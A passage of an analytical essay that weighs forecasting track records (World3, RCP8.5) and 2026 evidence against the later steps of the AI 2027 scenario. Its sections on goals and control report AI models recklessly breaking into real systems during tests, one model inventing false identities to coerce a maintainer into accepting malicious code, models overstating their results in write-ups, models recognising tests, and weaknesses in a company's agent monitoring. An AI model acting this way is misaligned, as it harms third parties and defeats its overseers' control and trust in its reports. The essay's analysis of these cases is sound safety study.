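Nebel and colleagues changed the model itself, using a computer to repeatedly adjust 35 of its parameters so that World3 fit about fifty years of data more closely. Their overall error measure was 0.332 for business as usual and 0.272 for the refitted model. The version with double the resources scored 0.347, slightly worse than business as usual, whereas Herrington had found it slightly better. In the refitted model, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030, and nearly three of those seven years have passed without one.

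Adjusting a model by computer only to improve its fit can make it less realistic, and some of the refitted values are hard to believe. The refit raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75% to 102%. It also lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116, which helped move the pollution peak about half a century later.

Nebel and colleagues considered the model valid only while its curves are rising, and not during a collapse, because people would then reorganise the economy. They also said its timing was unreliable, since resources and pollution, the possible causes of collapse, are the hardest variables to compare with data.

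### The critics and the authors' reply

Many critics claimed that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted collapse or the exhaustion of resources by 2000. Turner shows that it had not, so the absence of a collapse by then is no evidence against the book. But those years give it little support either. In their thirty-year update, Meadows, Randers and Meadows wrote that nothing since publication had invalidated the book's warnings, but very little could have, because none of its scenarios had turned downwards yet.

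The economists Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen had a stronger objection, which was that World3 has no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less of it and to find or invent substitutes. The modelers replied that even their scenarios with much faster technological progress than in the past ended in decline unless society's priorities changed too. Herrington adds that prices are a poor safeguard when they leave out the cost of pollution, and cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies amount to 6.4% of the world's output.

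Solow and Kaysen had no reason to expect less growth than the standard run projected before resources became scarce. They disagreed with *The Limits to Growth* about what people would do after that, so the standard run's good fit to the data up to 2000 or 2010 couldn't settle the argument.

By about 1990, it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, which favoured the economists. Jørgen Randers, a co-author of The Limits to Growth, came to expect that pollution rather than resource depletion would end growth. He and his co-authors could fairly say that they had always warned of several limits, and that doubling the resources in World3 only changes the cause of the collapse. But someone who makes this argument can't also use the standard run's good fit as evidence that resources are running out. They need separate evidence that pollution will cause the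 collapse.

Other critics found that changing three of World3's industrial parameters by 10% greatly altered its results. When Turner repeated the exercise, the collapse still came, but only after industrial output per person had stayed level for decades. His result supports the model's forecast that a collapse would happen better than its forecast of when.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

RCP8.5 is one of four pathways that climate researchers developed in the 2000s, with projected emissions starting in 2005. By 2100, greenhouse gases in this pathway trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and climate models typically project more than 4°C of warming. According to *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024), researchers chose it to represent the top tenth of the scenarios then available. Nobody had designed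 those scenarios to be equally likely, so this didn't mean RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of being exceeded.

In January 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that people should stop presenting RCP8.5 as business as usual. They objected to the later part of the pathway, because reaching such high emissions generally requires the world to use about five times as much coal by 2100, which is more than some estimates of all recoverable coal.

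That August, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, using evidence from the scenario's early years. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario's, and that it was also the best match for emissions expected up to 2050 under existing and announced policies. They called its emissions in 2100 "still highly plausible". Hausfather and Peters replied that RCP8.5 was a problematic guide even to near-term emissions, and Schwalm and colleagues disagreed.

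The 1% match is weaker evidence than it seems. The next closest pathway, RCP2.6, was only 7.4% too low, yet it assumes deep emissions cuts and keeps warming to around 2°C or less. So the two pathways that best fitted the first fifteen years were the ones with the highest and lowest emissions in 2100.

The result also depends on whether researchers count the total, which includes emissions from land use such as clearing forests, or only emissions from fossil fuels. Eos' *The debate over the United Nations energy emissions projections* describes a comparison of fossil fuel emissions alone from 2005 to 2017. In that comparison, most high-emissions scenarios, including RCP8.5, were too high, largely because incomes had grown more slowly than expected. The scenarios that best match both the growth of fossil fuel and industrial emissions from 2005 to 2020 and the International Energy Agency's projections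 to 2050 lead to 2°C to 3°C of warming by 2100.

Schwalm and colleagues had good reason to care about the near term, since many decisions depend on the climate of the next thirty years. They based their case for 2050 on forecasts of energy policy as well as on past emissions. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* reports their view that emissions could change significantly by 2100. The fifteen-year match gave them very little support for 2100, and Hausfather and Peters's argument about coal was more relevant to that date.

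Expectations have since moved further from RCP8.5. In November 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, or 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully carried out their pledges. These are forecasts too, but they draw on evidence about future energy use, which a match with past emissions can't provide.

### Waiting for the paths to separate

World3 and RCP8.5 both matched important data well, but mostly for years when scenarios with very different endings still predicted similar values. A good fit to those years can't show which scenario is right, because the early data were about equally likely under each.

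Researchers can change one assumption in World3, run the model again and see whether the collapse still happens, as Turner did with extraction costs. *AI 2027* bases some of its dates on models, but no set of equations produces the theft of Agent-2 or the committee's vote, so nobody can rerun the whole story this way.

RCP8.5 unfolds more slowly than *AI 2027*. Emissions pathways separate over decades, which gives governments time to see which one the world is following and change course. In *AI 2027*, getting from full coding automation to superintelligence takes about a year. If that timing is right, people who wait for clear evidence that the world is following this scenario and not a slower one may have only months left to act.

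## The later steps of AI 2027 and the evidence that bears on each

Readers who don't want to wait for the paths to separate can look for evidence about the later steps themselves. The second half of *AI 2027* depends on six claims:

1. AI takes over coding.
2. AI takes over AI research.
3. This sets off an intelligence explosion.
4. The resulting systems have goals that their developers did not intend.
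5. Rivalry between companies and between countries prevents caution.
6. Humans lose control, unless they slow down in time.

A reader can accept any of these and still reject the next, so each needs its own evidence.

### AI takes over coding

By November 2026, public models had a 50% chance of completing some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that METR's time horizons, which mostly cover software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four months Kokotajlo had assumed in April.

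These results are evidence against predictions that AI progress would stall. They don't help much in deciding between AI 2027 and the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who also thought AI might soon do very well on benchmarks.

The speed-up that AI gives engineers is more relevant, but estimates of it vary widely. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited both an April survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average coding speed-up of 4x and a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20x. Companies have made real progress towards that if the survey is right, but have barely started if the study's estimate is correct.

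### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

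The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of results.

| Estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
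| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. However, it thought factors other than AI had contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that this might change soon.

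METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph on LessWrong and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted the data well. A jump from a new type of model needn't mean that AI is doing more of the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three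 of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did this to keep other developers from learning how to speed up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

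### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the calculation:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplies half the growth and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
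2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work done. Researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary speed-up may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 12, which fits surprisingly well. But Tadepalli points out that this figure comes from informal polls in which people answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that even a speed-up of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and wording.

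OpenAI asked its researchers the more concrete question of how much they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times over working with GPT-5.2. The total speed-up from AI must be larger, because GPT-5.2 was already useful.

Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The speed-up implied by OpenAI's survey would multiply this by about 1.1, for a total of about 1.4. That matches METR's figure for all developers but is well below its main estimate, so Tadepalli's explanation works only if that increase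 was larger or METR's measurement was wrong.

### Five months ahead of the story

In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to compare research speed with *AI 2027*. They calculated that a doubling in pace, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, means AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (Treating the 80% as a share of the doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74.) They judged this to be five months ahead of the scenario, which would put the same acceleration there around April 2027.

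The size of the lead depends on how the overall factor is converted to the research uplift in *AI 2027*. That uplift applies only to algorithms, which supply about half of progress, so an overall factor of 1.7 corresponds to an uplift of about 2.4. In the scenario, the uplift rises from 1.9 at the end of 2026 to 3 in January 2027, so with this conversion the lead is closer to two months. Either way, the quantity that had scored worst in February was now ahead of schedule.

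That seems to contradict the August grade, when the team put overall progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, November 2026 would correspond to about June 2026 in the story. But the August figure averaged many measures, such as revenue and computing power, over the whole period since April 2025, while METR estimated how fast one company's models were improving at the end of that period. Both could be right, since the pace at the end of a period can be faster than the average.

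The team had also expected far less acceleration. Even Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027*, largely because the team expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, *AI 2027* was closer to the actual speed-up than this revision.

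A result that surprises both sides can still favour one of them. If Kokotajlo's model implied a 3% chance of the result and a skeptic put it at 0.5%, the likelihood ratio would be 6 in Kokotajlo's favour. Nobody recorded a skeptic's probability beforehand, although Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Measurement error is also a more likely explanation when both sides thought the result very unlikely.

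### The new forecasts

The November update reports that every author now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

They used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
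|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the team's full model, keeping only paths with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the paths must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the faster paths usually don't match it. As in August, the methods are not independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of that data. The team described its analysis of why the model had been wrong as highly preliminary.

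Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have shifted to earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. When growth is self-reinforcing, small differences in acceleration can make large differences in dates, and past measurements are noisy. Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their minds sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing a fast internal pace. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, so METR's estimate was only modest further evidence for anyone who believed that document.

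### What AI can discover on its own

A superhuman AI researcher must come up with good ideas, as well as help people test theirs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Even after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

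This fits METR's finding that AI isn't yet doing the most important research alone. AI can run experiments and write code fast enough to double a company's pace while people still choose what to try. The Epoch result supports the view that the remaining human work will be hard to automate, but only mildly, because AI 2027 doesn't claim that AI can already replace the best researchers. Repeating the test in 2027 with a method that none of the models has seen would be more informative.

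### From faster research to an explosion

AI could take over AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) separated the two questions by asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers by 2027.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the feedback loop could keep accelerating without more computing power and considers what METR's estimate implies for each of the loop's three links.

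| Link | What Davidson concludes |
|---|---|
| Better AI provides more research work | Much stronger than expected |
| More research work increases total research effort | Slightly stronger than expected |
| More research effort produces better AI | Somewhat stronger than expected |

The middle link is the most disputed, because researchers may have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. METR's estimate is evidence against the view that extra research work would barely help unless computing power also grew faster. It doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones.

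Davidson considers the evidence a moderate reason to expect an explosion and thinks "it could still go either way". That seems right, because a single doubling in pace could be followed by an explosion or by faster but steady progress. As Cotra's third step shows, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the higher pace. If the speed-up kept rising, say from twofold to fourfold, without faster growth in computing power, that would be evidence for an explosion over steady progress.

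### Goals that nobody intended

The AI misbehaviour that investigators examined in 2026 was less extreme than Agent-4's plot against its developers.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

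Claude Mythos 5 did use deception in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the model created false identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

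These cases are good evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want, and that a model can recognise harm without avoiding it. This counts against Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment. It is much less help in deciding between Kokotajlo's view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor, because people who regard AI as a normal technology also expect it to cause accidents. In these incidents, the models went too far in pursuing assigned tasks, whereas Agent-4 pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

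Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their outputs also described the situation as a test more often. The models may have become safer, or better at recognising tests. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a similar problem with Agent-4. It will be hard to tell which explanation is right until researchers can build tests that models can't distinguish from real work, or can determine a model's aims from its internal workings.

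### Rivalry and caution

The politics of 2026 partly resembled the race that keeps OpenBrain from stopping. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. A METR assessment under way at the time found that Anthropic was improving its own models at double the earlier rate. Competition could explain why Anthropic had not slowed down, but Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow, and less than two months had passed since his call.

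Governments mostly chose voluntary measures. Companies signed a set of commitments with President Trump in September, and Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In *AI 2027*, the government instead tightens its hold on the leading company. The commitments are compatible with the scenario's claim about rivalry, because they don't require anyone to give up a lead. But many people who expect slower progress would also predict such commitments from an administration that encourages companies to police themselves.

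The United States and China have talked more than the scenario might suggest. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), but he gave no details. Human leaders discussing limits before superintelligence arrives is mild evidence against the scenario's race ending, in which AI systems make a sham deal with each other. An agreement on limits that both countries could verify would be much stronger evidence, because rivals can hold talks without giving anything up.

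### Losing control or slowing down

Nobody has observed humans losing control of AI in the sense *AI 2027* describes, so evidence about this step comes from how well companies control their current systems. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems. The test doesn't show that any model was trying to exploit the vulnerabilities.

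Outsiders also have trouble knowing when danger is rising. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated how fast progress was accelerating.

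Anthropic has a separate threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. When it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. Anthropic's response will show how much its own warning signs constrain it. It gave METR unusually deep access, which is encouraging, but partway through it dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

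The slowdown ending is still possible, and may start earlier than in the story. Company leaders were publicly discussing a slowdown about a year before the story's committee votes on one, and the team behind AI 2027 now wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Other researchers think even less time is left. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months. That is a judgement about where current trends lead, not an observation that the last step has begun.

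### What would separate the views in 2027

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI at all, but says it would have been better to predict the intermediate steps too. The table suggests some intermediate predictions for 2027. The second column lists results that would support the later steps of *AI 2027*, and the third lists results that would support its critics. If companies deliberately slow down, a lack of progress on the first three claims would no longer count against the scenario, because its authors' forecasts assume no slowdown.

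| Claim | More likely if the scenario is right | More likely if its critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over coding | A leading company keeps speeding up with almost no human engineers | Companies still need many engineers to direct and check AI |
| AI takes over research | Models match new human training methods they have never seen | Models still achieve only a small part of the gain |
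| An explosion follows | The speed-up rises well above 2 while computing power stays on trend | The speed-up levels off, or extra computing power explains it |
| AI has unintended goals | Investigators find a model hiding the same unassigned aim across many tasks | Failures remain isolated, even in tests that models can't recognise |
| Rivalry prevents caution | Companies or governments reject costly safeguards because a rival is close | The United States and China adopt limits they can verify |
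| Humans lose control | A company can't reliably stop or correct its own AI systems | Companies detect misbehaviour early and withdraw the systems responsible |
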